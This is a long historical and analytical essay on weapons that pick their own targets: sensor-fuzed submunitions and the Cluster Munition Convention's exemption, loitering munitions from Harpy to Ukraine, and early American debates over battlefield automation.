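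The second version of BONUS, the Mk II, checks each object against a target profile using a laser and infrared sensors. The laser measures the object's shape, and the submunition rejects anything too high, too low or too wide. The infrared sensors measure the object's heat, which must also fall within the profile. The first version had only the infrared sensors.

If both readings match, an explosive charge folds a metal dish into a slug and drives it down at more than two kilometres per second, so it covers 200 metres in about a tenth of a second. The slug can pierce over 130 millimetres of armour, and it strikes from above, where a tank's armour is usually thinnest. If nothing matches, the submunition destroys itself after a set time or when it hits the ground. If self-destruction fails, another feature is meant to make it inert.

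The American CBU-105 does this on a larger scale. The bomb releases ten canisters on parachutes. Near the ground, each canister drops its parachute, fires a small rocket that makes it spin and climb, and throws out four warheads called Skeets. One bomb scatters 40 warheads over about 1,500 by 500 feet, or seven hectares. Each Skeet searches its own patch with heat and laser sensors. If it finds no target, it destroys itself eight seconds after launch or about 50 feet above the ground. The aircraft's crew cannot know in advance which vehicles in those seven hectares the warheads will attack.

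A vehicle's heat and shape also do not show which side it belongs to. Of the weapons Jenzen-Jones examines, only the latest Russian submunitions, of the SPBE family, can work with an identification friend or foe system. Users of the others have to keep friendly vehicles out of the area.

### Iraq, 2003

The US Army and Air Force first used sensor-fuzed weapons in combat during the invasion of Iraq. The Army fired 108 SADARM shells, which carry two submunitions each, and counted 48 destroyed vehicles, or one for every four or five submunitions. It had stopped buying SADARM three years earlier because of its cost and poor reliability. Two artillery officers reported that commanders still asked for SADARM instead of massed artillery fire against stationary vehicles.

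The Air Force used the CBU-105 near Kirkuk in April 2003. American and Kurdish troops had met strong resistance along a four-kilometre ridge, which held armoured vehicles, artillery, supply trucks and soldiers. Senior Master Sergeant John Knight, who directed air strikes for a Special Forces unit, called in 16 of the bombs, which carried 640 Skeets in total. Knight said that within five minutes they had destroyed more than 16 ordinary bombs could have. This account comes from Textron, which made the bomb. Knight also credited the CBU-105 with a "zero dud rate", meaning every warhead exploded or destroyed itself, but Jenzen-Jones notes that evidence from actual use contradicts this.

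An attack on a defended ridge is a poor test of whether the warheads can tell a tank from a bus. According to Jenzen-Jones, newer models are better at separating military from civilian vehicles, but the older ones still in service have only a limited ability to do so. The Skeet's warhead also throws 16 smaller slugs around the main one to hit people and unarmoured vehicles near the target. Protecting civilians therefore depends heavily on whoever chooses the area to attack, as it does with mines. But that person knows the warheads will stop searching within seconds, whereas a mine may stay active for months.

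### The five tests

The Convention on Cluster Munitions bans munitions that release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each, but Article 2(2)(c) exempts any munition that passes all of five tests. Their stated purpose is "to avoid indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions". The table applies the tests to BONUS, the CBU-105 and SMArt 155, a German shell that works much like BONUS but adds radar sensors and descends by parachute.

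| Test | SMArt 155 | BONUS | CBU-105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten submunitions | Pass (2) | Pass (2) | Fail (40) |
| Each weighs more than 4 kg | Pass (6–7 kg) | Pass (6.5 kg) | Fail (3.4 kg) |
| Each is "designed to detect and engage a single target object" | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature | Pass | Pass | Pass |
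| Result | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |

The CBU-105 thus fails only the tests of number and weight, neither of which concerns its sensors. It is also the only one of the three that steers itself to the target area, but the treaty has no test for how accurately a shell or bomb arrives. Rae McGrath, a veteran campaigner against mines, wrote in 2009 that neither the number nor the weight limit can be shown to prevent the harms described in the treaty. His criticism of the number limit seems too harsh, since a bomb that releases 40 warheads can hit 40 wrong targets. The weight limit is harder to defend on humanitarian grounds, although fewer heavy submunitions fit in a shell.

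The "single target object" in the third test need not be military. A submunition that homes in on any warm vehicle of roughly the right size would pass, even if it could not distinguish an armoured personnel carrier from a delivery van. Other laws still forbid soldiers from using such a weapon indiscriminately.

### How governments came to exempt these weapons

The campaign against cluster munitions was largely about duds, the bomblets that fail to explode and later kill farmers and children. Up to four million bomblets fell on Lebanon during the 2006 war, according to Riordan's introductory note for the United Nations, *Convention on Cluster Munitions*. In February 2007, 46 governments meeting in Oslo promised a treaty by the end of 2008 that would ban cluster munitions causing "unacceptable harm to civilians", but they did not say which ones those were.

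Borrie (2009), in *Unacceptable Harm*, uses interviews and his own attendance at the talks to reconstruct the argument that followed. Germany, where SMArt 155 is made, wanted to replace the older weapons that saturate an area with sensor-fuzed ones over time. About 15 governments, mostly American allies, became known as the "like-minded". France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Denmark and the UK were the most active. One of their main concerns was that the ban would cover sensor-fuzed weapons they owned or hoped to buy. Many African, Latin American and Asian governments wanted no exemptions for explosive submunitions at all. According to Borrie (2008), in *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won*, organisers called them the "teetotallers", and Costa Rica, Indonesia and Lebanon were among the most prominent.

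A May 2007 draft of the treaty exempted little except sensor-fuzed weapons. The next draft, for a conference in Vienna that December, banned everything that released explosive submunitions and left three blank spaces for exemptions, so any government that wanted to keep a weapon had to make a case for it. The British and Swiss argued for the M85, an Israeli-designed bomblet that is supposed to destroy itself if it fails to explode on impact. At Vienna, Norwegian researchers and Colin King, a former British Army bomb disposal expert, presented evidence from Lebanon that the M85 left far more duds than its defenders claimed, and after that few delegates trusted manufacturers' failure rates.

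Sensor-fuzed weapons had no comparable record against them, partly because armed forces had hardly used them. At the next conference, in Wellington in February 2008, campaigners argued that this lack of evidence should count against the weapons. Human Rights Watch (2008) responded to presentations by King and by Thomas Frisch of Germany. Frisch had spoken of the difference these weapons made on the ground, which the organisation called a "difference in theory". It cited King's warnings that the target a submunition homes in on "could easily be a civilian vehicle" and that a broad exemption might let governments build less accurate versions with many more submunitions. It argued that governments had to prove that the weapons did not cause unacceptable harm.

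Human Rights Watch also told the conference that only one type of sensor-fuzed weapon had been used, in small numbers, in Iraq. Jenzen-Jones lists two, and reproduces a photograph, credited to Human Rights Watch, of a SADARM submunition that failed to explode there. But the organisation's complaint about the evidence was fair, because the accounts of success that Jenzen-Jones cites come from the manufacturer and from soldiers who had used the weapons.

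Norway, which had started the process, was an important supporter of the exemption. At Wellington it surprised some advocates of a total ban by saying that it had never wanted to ban every weapon with submunitions, only those with the harmful effects. France had a practical reason to agree, since keeping BONUS made it easier to give up its other cluster munitions. An internal review had found that most of them were of limited use and that BONUS could do part of their job.

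The final talks took place in Dublin in May 2008. Don MacKay, the New Zealand ambassador who led the work on the definition, assessed each proposed exemption by its likely effect on civilians. He had said beforehand that he would also ask opponents of an exemption what problems the weapon had caused or would cause. This question favored sensor-fuzed weapons, which had caused few known problems, and put the burden of proof back on their critics.

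The campaigners were divided. Their coalition's slogan was "no exceptions", but its negotiators thought that if they refused to discuss exemptions, the like-minded governments would write the text without them. Richard Moyes, one of the negotiators, argued that what defines a cluster munition is that it distributes explosive force across an area. This argument helped defeat the case for exempting the M85 while leaving room to exempt SMArt 155. Norway then proposed an exemption for weapons that met several conditions at once. The coalition's negotiators were delighted, because the treaty would still outlaw nearly every cluster munition that the governments present possessed. Many of the campaigners they represented thought they had conceded too much, and Moyes and the coalition's coordinator, Thomas Nash, spent a difficult morning hearing their complaints.

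The weight limits also came from Norway, where the defence scientist Ove Dullum had suggested them to close loopholes. France backed the upper limit, now 20 kilograms, to protect a missile it used against runways. The lower limit and the limit on numbers brought the CBU-105 under the ban. Textron's representatives had argued to officials and campaigners that the company's bomb attacked individual targets and left few live duds. But the United States sent no delegation to Dublin to argue for the weapon.

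MacKay's draft of 22 May required a submunition to "locate and engage a point target within a pre-defined area". The final text drops the last four words, the only ones that limited where a submunition could search for its target. Governments adopted the treaty on 30 May, 107 in all. Several African delegations disliked parts of it but accepted it as a package.

### Whether anyone objected to a machine choosing the target

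Borrie's account of the negotiations over the definition mentions no one who objected to a machine, rather than a person, choosing the target. The closest was the warning about civilian vehicles, but that was an objection to poor sensors, like the campaigners' complaint that a land mine cannot tell a soldier's footstep from a child's.

The question might understandably not have occurred to people who had spent years clearing bomblets. With an ordinary cluster bomb, a person chooses an area and the bomblets explode across it, so neither a person nor a machine selects the individual vehicles or people that they hit. With a sensor-fuzed weapon, a person still chooses the area, but a sensor filters what is hit within it. Compared with the weapon it replaced, the sensor-fuzed weapon reduced the harm without taking over any choice that a person had been making. Riordan's note likewise attributes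 the exemption to the small number of submunitions and the absence of wide-area effects.

The comparison looks different if the alternative is a guided missile that a soldier aims at one tank. The soldier chooses the vehicle, whereas a commander who fires BONUS leaves that choice to the submunition. The treaty has no rule about replacing one weapon with the other. It does make a weapon's ability to detect its own target a condition of staying legal, and anyone worried about precedents can reasonably point to that. But the governments meant this condition as a limit on area attacks. They had not debated whether machines should select targets, so it would be a stretch to say that they approved of the practice.

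Moyes and Nash, who had negotiated the exemption on the campaigners' behalf, went on to found Article 36, the group behind the idea of meaningful human control. They were among the first to raise the question of human control, which the talks had not addressed.

### Yemen, Syria and Ukraine

The treaty took effect in August 2010, without the United States, Russia or Saudi Arabia. In 2015, during the Saudi-led air campaign in Yemen, Human Rights Watch photographed a Skeet near al-Amar. Critics could condemn the CBU-105 as a banned cluster munition, so they did not need to ask who or what had chosen its targets.

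Russia's sensor-fuzed bomb, the RBK-500 SPBE, carries 15 submunitions, which is also too many to qualify for the treaty's exclusion. Jenzen-Jones reproduces a photograph of one of its submunitions that failed to explode in Syria in October 2015. The armed group Jabhat al-Nusra issued a video on how to reuse such duds. Making submunitions safer to handle also makes them easier to collect and turn into roadside bombs.

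In October 2021 Jenzen-Jones wrote that neither SMArt 155 nor BONUS had been used in combat. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Germany supplied Ukraine with SMArt 155 shells, and Ukrainian gunners have fired both types at Russian vehicles. Germany has joined the convention, but it could lawfully send the shells because they pass all five tests.

The controversy over cluster munitions in Ukraine was about the older kind. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States* reports that the US government expressed deep alarm at Russia's use of them in 2022, then announced in July 2023 that it would send its own. That month the House of Representatives rejected a measure to forbid such transfers by 276 votes to 147.

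## Loitering munitions from Harpy to the war in Ukraine

Harpy, an Israeli drone, can search for a target for up to nine hours, whereas a BONUS submunition searches for less than four seconds. Israel Aircraft Industries, now Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), began developing Harpy in the 1980s to destroy the radars that guide air defence missiles. Some specialists call it the first loitering munition, an expendable uncrewed aircraft that waits over an area and dives into a target. According to their manufacturers, most later types attack only after a person has approved the target.

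### How Harpy finds a radar

A radar gives away its position when it transmits, so a crew that expects an attack switches it off. A missile homing on the signal may then miss, but a drone that can wait will still be overhead when the crew switches the radar on again. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, describe how Harpy does this:

1. Before launch, soldiers enter the area to search and the frequency bands of the radars they want to destroy.
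2. The drone flies to the area, which may be 200 kilometres away, and circles.
3. Its receiver listens for signals in those bands.
4. When it picks up a match, it dives at the transmitter.
5. If the signal stops, it breaks off the attack and goes back to circling.

Nobody has to approve the dive, so a Harpy used in this way is an autonomous weapon. IAI itself has described Harpy as a "Fire and Forget autonomous weapon" (quoted in Watts and Bode, *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue*, 2023).

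Harpy's target profile is narrow, since few things other than radars send out the signals it homes in on. But the profile includes nothing about the surroundings, so Harpy would dive at a radar beside a clinic just as it would at one on an empty hill. The soldiers who chose the search area may not know who will be there when Harpy attacks hours later.

IAI has sold Harpy to China, India, South Korea and Turkey, and possibly to Chile. Harpy's use in autonomous mode in combat is unconfirmed. Around 2000 IAI developed a data link that lets an operator assign targets from a distance, so footage of a Harpy hitting a radar would not show whether an operator or the weapon had selected the target.

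### The dispute over China

China bought its Harpies in 1994. DefenceTalk reports that the sale covered 100 drones and had American approval. In 2003 China signed a contract with IAI to upgrade them. The United States demanded that Israel cancel the work even though, according to Flight International, Harpy contained no American subsystems.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Israel Seek to Cut Deal On China Arms Sales* gives the reasons. In 2004 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission warned that the drones threatened command centres on Taiwan and American forces in the region. Officials also feared that IAI would add sensors that could find a radar even when it was switched off, removing the radar crew's main defence. The Israeli newspaper Ha'aretz reported that the United States had suspended cooperation with Israel on a new fighter aircraft and demanded details of more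 than 60 Israeli deals with China.

In August 2005 the United States and Israel signed a classified memorandum. In a joint statement, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Israel Reach China Arms Deal*, they promised to restore confidence in "the technology security area". Israel gave up the upgrade. Accounts differ on what happened to the equipment China had sent back. According to Ha'aretz, Israel would probably keep it and pay compensation, while Globes' *Harpy UAV compromise with US* reported that Washington had dropped its demand that Israel confiscate the drones.

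The objections in these reports concern who would own the weapon and how well it would work. None of the reports mentions an objection to Harpy attacking without a person's approval, and Washington had accepted the sale of that version in the 1990s. Flight International reported that an improved Harpy would have a camera and a data link that let soldiers assign targets. If China had ordered this version, the United States was blocking a change that could have given people more control over each attack.

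Taiwan had also worried about the upgrade. It later developed its own drone for attacking radars, the Chien Hsiang, which analysts describe as a near-copy of Harpy. The state institute that makes the drone calls the resemblance coincidental. It planned to build 104.

### Harop and the return of the operator

IAI began work on Harop in the late 1990s and unveiled it in 2009. Like Harpy, Harop flies to its waiting area by itself, but it also has a camera that sends live video to an operator. The operator picks a target on the screen and orders the attack. Harop then follows the target and dives, and the operator can call off the dive and try again. Under US policy definitions, a Harop used this way is semi-autonomous, which makes it less autonomous than the older Harpy.

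The sensors probably explain much of this. A radar's signal largely identifies it, whereas a vehicle on a video screen may belong to anyone, and software of the time was poor at telling vehicles apart. The US Navy made a similar choice when it gave Phalanx a camera and left the search for boats to an operator. It had also withdrawn its Tomahawk anti-ship missile, which could search for a ship by itself. IAI's Mini Harpy, unveiled in 2019, can attack a transmitting radar by itself but relies on an operator for targets that it finds with its camera.

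From about 2010 companies also built smaller loitering munitions for infantry and special forces. The operator of the American Switchblade 300 points its camera at anything of interest while the onboard computer flies it. Once the operator designates a target, Switchblade follows it even if it moves. Russia's Lancet-3, which is mainly for attacking armoured vehicles, can receive information about targets from a separate reconnaissance drone. Its maker also says that the operator approves each strike.

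| Weapon | What it does by itself | Who picks the target, by the published accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Harpy (Israel) | Searches for radar signals and dives | The weapon, within an area and frequency bands that soldiers set |
| Mini Harpy (Israel) | Searches for radar signals, or follows a chosen target | The weapon if the target is transmitting, otherwise the operator |
| Harop (Israel) | Flies to its waiting area, follows a chosen target and dives | The operator, on live video |
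| SkyStriker (Israel) | Flies to its waiting area, follows a chosen target and dives | The operator, by dragging an icon on a screen |
| Switchblade 300 (United States) | Flies where the operator points the camera and follows a chosen target | The operator |
| Shahed-136 (Iran) | Flies to stored coordinates | Whoever enters the coordinates |

Armies may not use the weapons as the table describes. The first suspected combat use of a loitering munition was in April 2016, when Armenia accused Azerbaijan of hitting a bus with a Harop and killing seven volunteers on their way to Nagorno-Karabakh, a region both countries claimed. IAI's description of the Harop implies that an operator chose the bus on video, which would mean a person decided on the attack, but nobody outside Azerbaijan's forces can check this.

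By the war of autumn 2020, Azerbaijan had about 230 loitering munitions of three Israeli types. It reportedly converted old biplanes to remote control and flew them towards Armenian air defences as bait. When the Armenian crews tracked the biplanes, Harops picked up the radar signals and dived at the radars. Some analysts say that Harop does this autonomously, while IAI calls it a human-in-the-loop weapon. Both could be right if the drone has more than one mode.

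### The data link and what jamming does to it

An operator's control depends on a radio link that carries video to the operator and commands to the munition. Elbit Systems, which makes SkyStriker, says the operator can stop an attack up to two seconds before impact. If a child runs into the street three seconds before impact, the operator could in principle stop the attack, but only if the video is still arriving and the command gets through.

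Jamming drowns out a signal with a stronger one. Suppose a drone is 10 kilometres from its operator and 500 metres from a jammer beside the target, and the operator and jammer transmit with equal power. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so in open air the jammer's signal reaches the drone 400 times as strong as the operator's. Directional antennas and frequency changes help the operator, but the imbalance grows as the drone approaches the target. The link is therefore most likely to fail near the end of the flight, when the operator has the best view of the target and the most reason to call off the attack.

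A drone's behavior after it loses its link depends on its programming and on whether the operator has picked a target. If the operator hasn't, a weapon that requires approval has to abandon the attack, and the army loses a drone. If the operator has, the drone can finish the attack by following the target's image, but nobody can abort it. Engineers could also program the drone to search for its own target after losing the link, which would make it an autonomous weapon even if the same model normally waits for approval.

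Jammers also block the satellite signals that drones use to navigate. Several companies advertise navigation that works without those signals, but it does not help a drone select a target.

Jamming thus gives armies a practical reason to remove the requirement for approval, whatever their policy. Wahid Nawabi, who runs AeroVironment, the maker of Switchblade, has said that the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today". Bode and Watts quote the remark as evidence that armies may leave such features unused only until they think they need them.

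### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In the spring of 2021, news outlets around the world reported that a robot might have hunted people by itself for the first time. The robot was the Kargu-2, a seven-kilogram quadcopter that is made by the Turkish company STM and can fly for 30 minutes.

The story rested mainly on two sentences in United Nations (2021), a 548-page report by a panel of experts investigating violations of the arms embargo on Libya. They appear in a passage on how foreign weapons had changed the war. In March 2020, forces allied with the government in Tripoli began an offensive, with Turkish support, against those of General Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down and "remotely engaged" Haftar's convoys and retreating soldiers. It added that the autonomous systems "were programmed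 to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator.

The word "or" leaves it unclear which weapons attacked whom, and "remotely engaged" could describe an operator at a screen. The sentence about programming describes what the weapons were set up to do and does not report any attack made without a link. The next paragraph mentions "significant casualties", but the grammar suggests that the panel meant Haftar's Pantsir air defence vehicles. A footnote lists the sources for the whole account of the fighting, including confidential military sources and social media commentary, so a reader cannot tell which of them support the claim about the Kargu-2.

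Much of the press coverage was bolder. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) said that nobody knew whether the drone had killed any soldiers, but that the panel implied it probably had. Even a sceptical article by James Vincent in The Verge attributed the casualties to Haftar's forces in general. Rešlová's teaching case for the International Committee of the Red Cross, *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reprints Vincent's article next to the panel's text, which makes the difference easy to see. Lawyers quickly pointed out the gap. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the panel did not say for certain that the systems had killed anyone.

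Vincent interviewed two researchers who interpreted the evidence differently. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies unconventional weapons, thought the panel "heavily implies" that machine learning had picked targets. Jack McDonald, of King's College London, accepted that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously but said that nobody knew whether it had been. Long-range rockets and howitzers were also firing in that battle, which makes it harder to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

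STM's statements changed after the story broke. In 2018 it had advertised the Kargu-2 as having "both autonomous and manual modes", and a promotional video showed the drone detecting and hitting a parked pick-up truck. In 2021 the company said that an operator performs every strike. Its chief executive, Hakan Güleryüz, said that the drone could not select a target and attack "unless an operator pushes the button". Bode and Watts think that STM probably changed its language and not the drone. This is the most likely explanation, but the earlier advertisements are also weak evidence that the drone could choose its own targets. The 2018 video offers autonomous "fire-and-forget" attack "through entry of the target coordinates", and a drone sent to coordinates does not search for a target.

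If a Kargu-2 did choose its own targets, it was not the first weapon able to do so, since Harpy is decades older. But Harpy targets radars, and Kallenborn pointed out that a child walking down the street does not have a powerful radar in a backpack, while image recognition software might mistake the child for a soldier. Autonomous use is also hard to prove, Kallenborn explained, because a Kargu-2 "used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually".

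### The 2023 study

The most systematic account of these weapons is by Bode and Watts, published in May 2023 in collaboration with Article 36. They collected public information on 24 loitering munitions from companies in ten countries and studied how armed forces had used such weapons in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine up to January 2023.

Manufacturers presented most of the 24 loitering munitions that Bode and Watts studied as needing a person's approval for each strike, and most let the operator abort. All 24 could navigate by themselves to some extent, and at least eight appeared to have software that recognises targets or objects. Bode and Watts concluded that many of the weapons have a latent ability to attack without a person, but they could not establish whether anyone had used it.

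They raise three areas of concern:

- **Uncertain human control.** A drone may fly for hours before it asks for approval, and the scene may change in the meantime. A tired soldier near the front line, looking at a small screen, may simply trust what the software proposes.
- **Attacks on people and in towns.** Makers advertise 18 of the 24 for use in populated areas, and 14 have what the study calls anti-personnel target profiles.
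- **Wide-area effects.** Nobody knows at launch exactly where the warhead will explode, and some types can carry thermobaric warheads, which produce a larger blast than ordinary explosives.

Elsewhere in the study, 14 is the number of types that can carry a fragmentation warhead, which is designed to hit people. A weapon that can carry this warhead does not necessarily have sensors that can recognise a person, and many of the 14 may leave that task entirely to the operator.

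The third concern is the least convincing for weapons whose operator approves each strike. According to the study, anti-personnel and anti-armour types have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres, and a circle of 50 kilometres' radius covers about 7,850 square kilometres. But a Kargu-2 warhead weighs at most 1.3 kilograms, and if a person picks the target on video, the uncertainty about where it will explode ends before the dive. The concern is much stronger for a weapon that searches for targets by itself.

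Bode and Watts acknowledge the limits of their evidence. Much of it comes from brochures, and manufacturers may exaggerate autonomy to customers and play it down before the United Nations. Armies rarely publish their rules for using the weapons. Michael Horowitz, co-author of the 2015 CNAS report, told Wired that what companies call autonomy is often just flight corrections on the way to a target that a person has identified. The study's firmest finding therefore concerns what the industry considers acceptable. In 2023 manufacturers still advertised human approval as the normal way to use these weapons, and Bode and Watts want a treaty to require it.

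### Machine guidance in Ukraine

By 2022 both sides in Ukraine were using loitering munitions. That March, Ukrainian officials said that a Russian KUB carrying a kilogram of explosives and metal balls had set fire to a roof in central Kyiv. People found and photographed other KUBs that had failed to explode, either because they malfunctioned or because Ukrainian jammers brought them down. The KUB can reportedly hit only stationary targets, so the danger it poses to a city does not depend on a machine judging who is a soldier.

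Jamming then pushed engineers on both sides towards machine guidance for the last stretch of flight. In the basic version, a pilot steers the drone by video and marks a target on the screen. Software stores what the target looks like, finds it in each new camera image, and steers the drone to keep it in the centre. If the link fails a few hundred metres out, the drone keeps flying towards the target. Switchblade and the Polish Warmate already had tracking of this kind, and the principle goes back to the Zaunkönig torpedo.

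A drone guided in this way is semi-autonomous, like Harop. It can still hit the wrong target, for instance if the tracker slips from a military truck to a similar vehicle beside it, and by then the pilot may be unable to stop it. A drone that loses its link and then searches for anything resembling a truck selects its own target. Both drones might carry the same camera and recognition software, so an observer could not tell them apart from the wreckage.

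Reports from Ukraine often blur this distinction. In October 2022 Lieutenant Colonel Yaroslav Honchar said that Ukraine already carried out "fully robotic operations, without human intervention", which leaves unclear who chose the targets. *Українські дрони з ШІ змінюють хід війни* (Коваленко, 2025) summarised a Financial Times report on AI-guided Ukrainian drones under a headline about strikes "without a pilot", which could mean that nobody was steering or that nobody had picked the target.

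People play a larger role in more recent accounts. *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* ("Without GPS and constant communication"), a 2026 article by the Ukrainian news agency УНН, reports that AI helps drones and missiles navigate, recognise targets and correct their course under jamming, but cannot yet fully replace the operator. *Meet the Drones Attacking Russia* (Korshak, 2026), a survey of the drones Ukraine sends against Russian supply lines, concludes that "it comes down to the pilots". Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect, so the pilot keeps control until impact.

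Ukrainians are now openly debating how much to leave to machines. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* is about how a country fighting for survival should balance autonomy and ethics.

Claims about how much machine guidance improves accuracy deserve caution. Armies often release videos of hits, but calculating a hit rate also requires counting the misses. The success rate in *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) is the share of Russian jet-powered drones that Ukraine shoots down, rather than a hit rate. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy, citing internal Russian documents, said in September 2026 that Moscow planned to spend heavily on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027, a sum Zoria puts at $12 billion.

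### Shahed-type drones

Russia's long-range attacks have relied heavily on the Iranian Shahed-136, a drone of about 200 kilograms that the Russian military calls Geran-2. By early 2023 Russia had reportedly ordered at least 2,400. News reports often call it a loitering munition, but Bode and Watts did not include it among their 24 loitering munitions because it may not be one. According to analysts they cite, it uses satellite or inertial navigation to fly to coordinates that someone has entered, and it cannot hit moving targets. Its operators may be able to send new coordinates during the flight. "One-way attack drone" is a better name, since it works much like a slow, cheap cruise missile.

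A Shahed used in this way does not choose its target. If it hits an apartment block, the cause may be a wrong coordinate, a navigation error, jamming, or a deliberate order. A version that used a camera to search for vehicles near its destination would be a different kind of weapon, even with the same airframe.

Iran also used drones during the 2026 war, launching them with missiles and aircraft against Kuwait on the night in March when Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es. If the drones were Shaheds flying to fixed coordinates, people had already chosen their targets, and the defenders had the difficult job of telling hostile aircraft from friendly ones.

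## Weapons and programmes whose automation was challenged

Several Americans challenged military automation well before 2012. In 1970 a senator criticised the Pentagon's sensor network in Southeast Asia, and in the 1980s computer scientists criticised the Pentagon's plans for artificial intelligence (AI). Later, by one insider's account, Pentagon leaders refused to field a missile that would have searched for targets by itself. Some of these critics came close to arguing that a person should decide whether to attack, but most objected on other grounds.

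### The electronic battlefield

In September 1966 the US defence secretary set up an office to stop North Vietnam from moving soldiers and supplies into the South. GAO's *Cost and Effectiveness of Electronic Sensor and Surveillance Systems*, a 1971 report, describes what it built. The first project was a barrier of wire, mines and sensors along the border zone. Troops cleared a strip 600 metres wide and 13 kilometres long before the fighting forced them to stop in June 1967. The second project, Igloo White, covered the roads through Laos from early 1968, and worked as follows:

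1. F-4 jets dropped sensors that detected sound and ground vibration.
2. A passing truck set off a sensor, which sent a radio signal.
3. Intelligence specialists at a centre in Thailand analysed the signals and reported targets to the air controllers.
4. The controllers normally sent a spotter aircraft to confirm the target by eye and direct the bombers.

Igloo White therefore had several people in the loop, although "normally" allows for attacks that nobody checked by eye. Its anti-personnel mines were much simpler and needed no human decision. The same jets scattered them to injure people in truck parks and to stop anyone from removing the sensors.

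In October 1969 General William Westmoreland, the Army's chief of staff, told the Association of the United States Army that a "quiet revolution in ground warfare" had taken place in Vietnam. He expected Americans to welcome machines that would replace soldiers wherever possible. But in *Gen. Westmoreland on the Army of the Future* he foresees "a more automated battlefield" on which mobile troops would still manoeuvre the enemy into a position where it made a good target.

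William Proxmire, a Democratic senator from Wisconsin, was the first to criticise the programme loudly in Congress. In a speech on 6 July 1970, he complained that the Pentagon had spent almost $2 billion on this "electronic battlefield" without asking Congress to authorise it as a weapon system (Congressional Record, 1970). More than 800 defence contractors had attended a classified briefing on the programme that January, but most members of Congress had never heard of it.

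Proxmire also warned that the sensors could not tell soldiers from women and children. He said that explosives dropped from the air to kill anyone who came near might wipe out whole villages and would remain a danger for years, like old land mines. These explosives were the part of the system that did act without a person, and campaigners against land mines made the same complaint in the 1990s. However, Proxmire said he did not necessarily oppose the programme. In his letter to the defence secretary, he asked seven sets of questions about matters such as purpose, cost, authorisation and effectiveness, but none about civilians or who decided to attack.

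### The Senate hearings of 1970

Three senators examined the electronic battlefield programme on 18, 19 and 24 November 1970, according to the catalogue entry for the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Investigation into electronic battlefield program* (1971). The sessions were closed. The Oregon Daily Emerald (1972), a student newspaper, published a hostile account of them. According to the newspaper, officers laid sensors on the table, and the sensors beeped in response to noise in the room. Senator Barry Goldwater said the technology might be one of the greatest advances in warfare since gunpowder. When an investigator asked about false alarms, a major replied that the term had been replaced by "non targetable activation".

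How to tell friend from enemy came up only briefly. Major General John Deane said an acoustic sensor might pick up voices, and someone might work out from the conversation that the speakers were enemy soldiers. Otherwise commanders had to know where their own forces were and use their judgement, and he thought the commanders he knew would not fire if they had doubts.

Deane's answer suited Igloo White, in which people chose the targets, but it depended on how much those people knew. According to GAO, the military used the sensors mainly in areas where it took any movement as a sign of hostile activity. An analyst in Thailand could see that something had moved on a road but usually could not tell a farmer's truck from an army truck. Whoever declared the area hostile had already made much of the decision, as happens with an automatic mode.

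The Oregon Daily Emerald article went further than the senators. Its author imagined a programming error that destroyed a neutral village, and an automated system that could perceive everything except a flag of surrender, because someone had forgotten to program it to recognise one. Nobody would know why the computer had ordered the bombing, and only machines could be held responsible. The author added that the Pentagon was paying for robot research at the Stanford Research Institute and MIT, where one robot could kick over wooden blocks and another could tell faces apart. Campaigners made more sober versions of the arguments about surrender and responsibility 40 years later, but in 1972 they appeared as satire near the end of a long article that was mostly about secrecy and money.

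The official response also focused mainly on cost. The chairman of the Armed Services Committee put it at no more than $1.685 billion, while the three senators found that Congress had appropriated $3.25 billion. GAO, which counted only the sensors and related munitions, put it at about $1.6 billion up to 1971. It thought the sensors had probably saved some American lives, but it could not say how many, or how much damage they had done to the enemy. It considered an objective evaluation impossible, so it left Congress and the administration to decide, as a question of policy, whether newer sensors were needed.

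Neither stopped the technology. By the summer of 1971 the Pentagon was handing the sensors over to the Army and the Air Force, and all the services had added sensor courses at their schools. South Vietnamese forces were placing and monitoring about 45 percent of the sensors in their own country. Igloo White ran until February 1973. Proxmire got much of the information he asked for, but the hearings produced no rule about automated attacks.

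### Computer scientists against Strategic Computing

The next challenge came from the people whose skills the Pentagon needed. American military agencies had paid for most AI research since around 1960, but according to the paper *Computing, research, and war*, they did not tie it to particular products until the 1980s. In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began the $600 million Strategic Computing Program. DARPA planned three demonstrations, one for each service: a self-driving land vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots, and a system to help commanders manage battles. Two of the three were meant to advise people, and a self-driving vehicle does not necessarily choose targets, but critics worried about where the research would lead.

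Many of them belonged to Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), an American association. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) traces its history from 1981 to 1992. Gary Chapman, CPSR's executive director, and David Bellin edited the 1987 book *Computers in Battle: Will They Work?*, which included a chapter on Strategic Computing by the computer scientist Jon Jacky. Jacky recalls in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* that the chapter described the tensions that arose when a "formerly benevolent sponsor" of general research became militant and political. It also criticised computer scientists who made excuses for the programme. In March 1987 Jacky raised concerns about "smart" weapons on the RISKS Forum, an online digest about the dangers of computer systems.

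Chapman wrote about autonomous weapons in the CPSR newsletter at about the same time. Stanford's *Arguments For*, part of a student project on such weapons, draws heavily on his work. He wrote that the Pentagon was interested in them because deaths of American soldiers in unpopular wars were politically damaging, Soviet forces were larger, and the number of young American men was falling. He objected that the policy left soldiers "at the mercy of the reliability of complex high technology weapons systems", with less and less control over their own fate.

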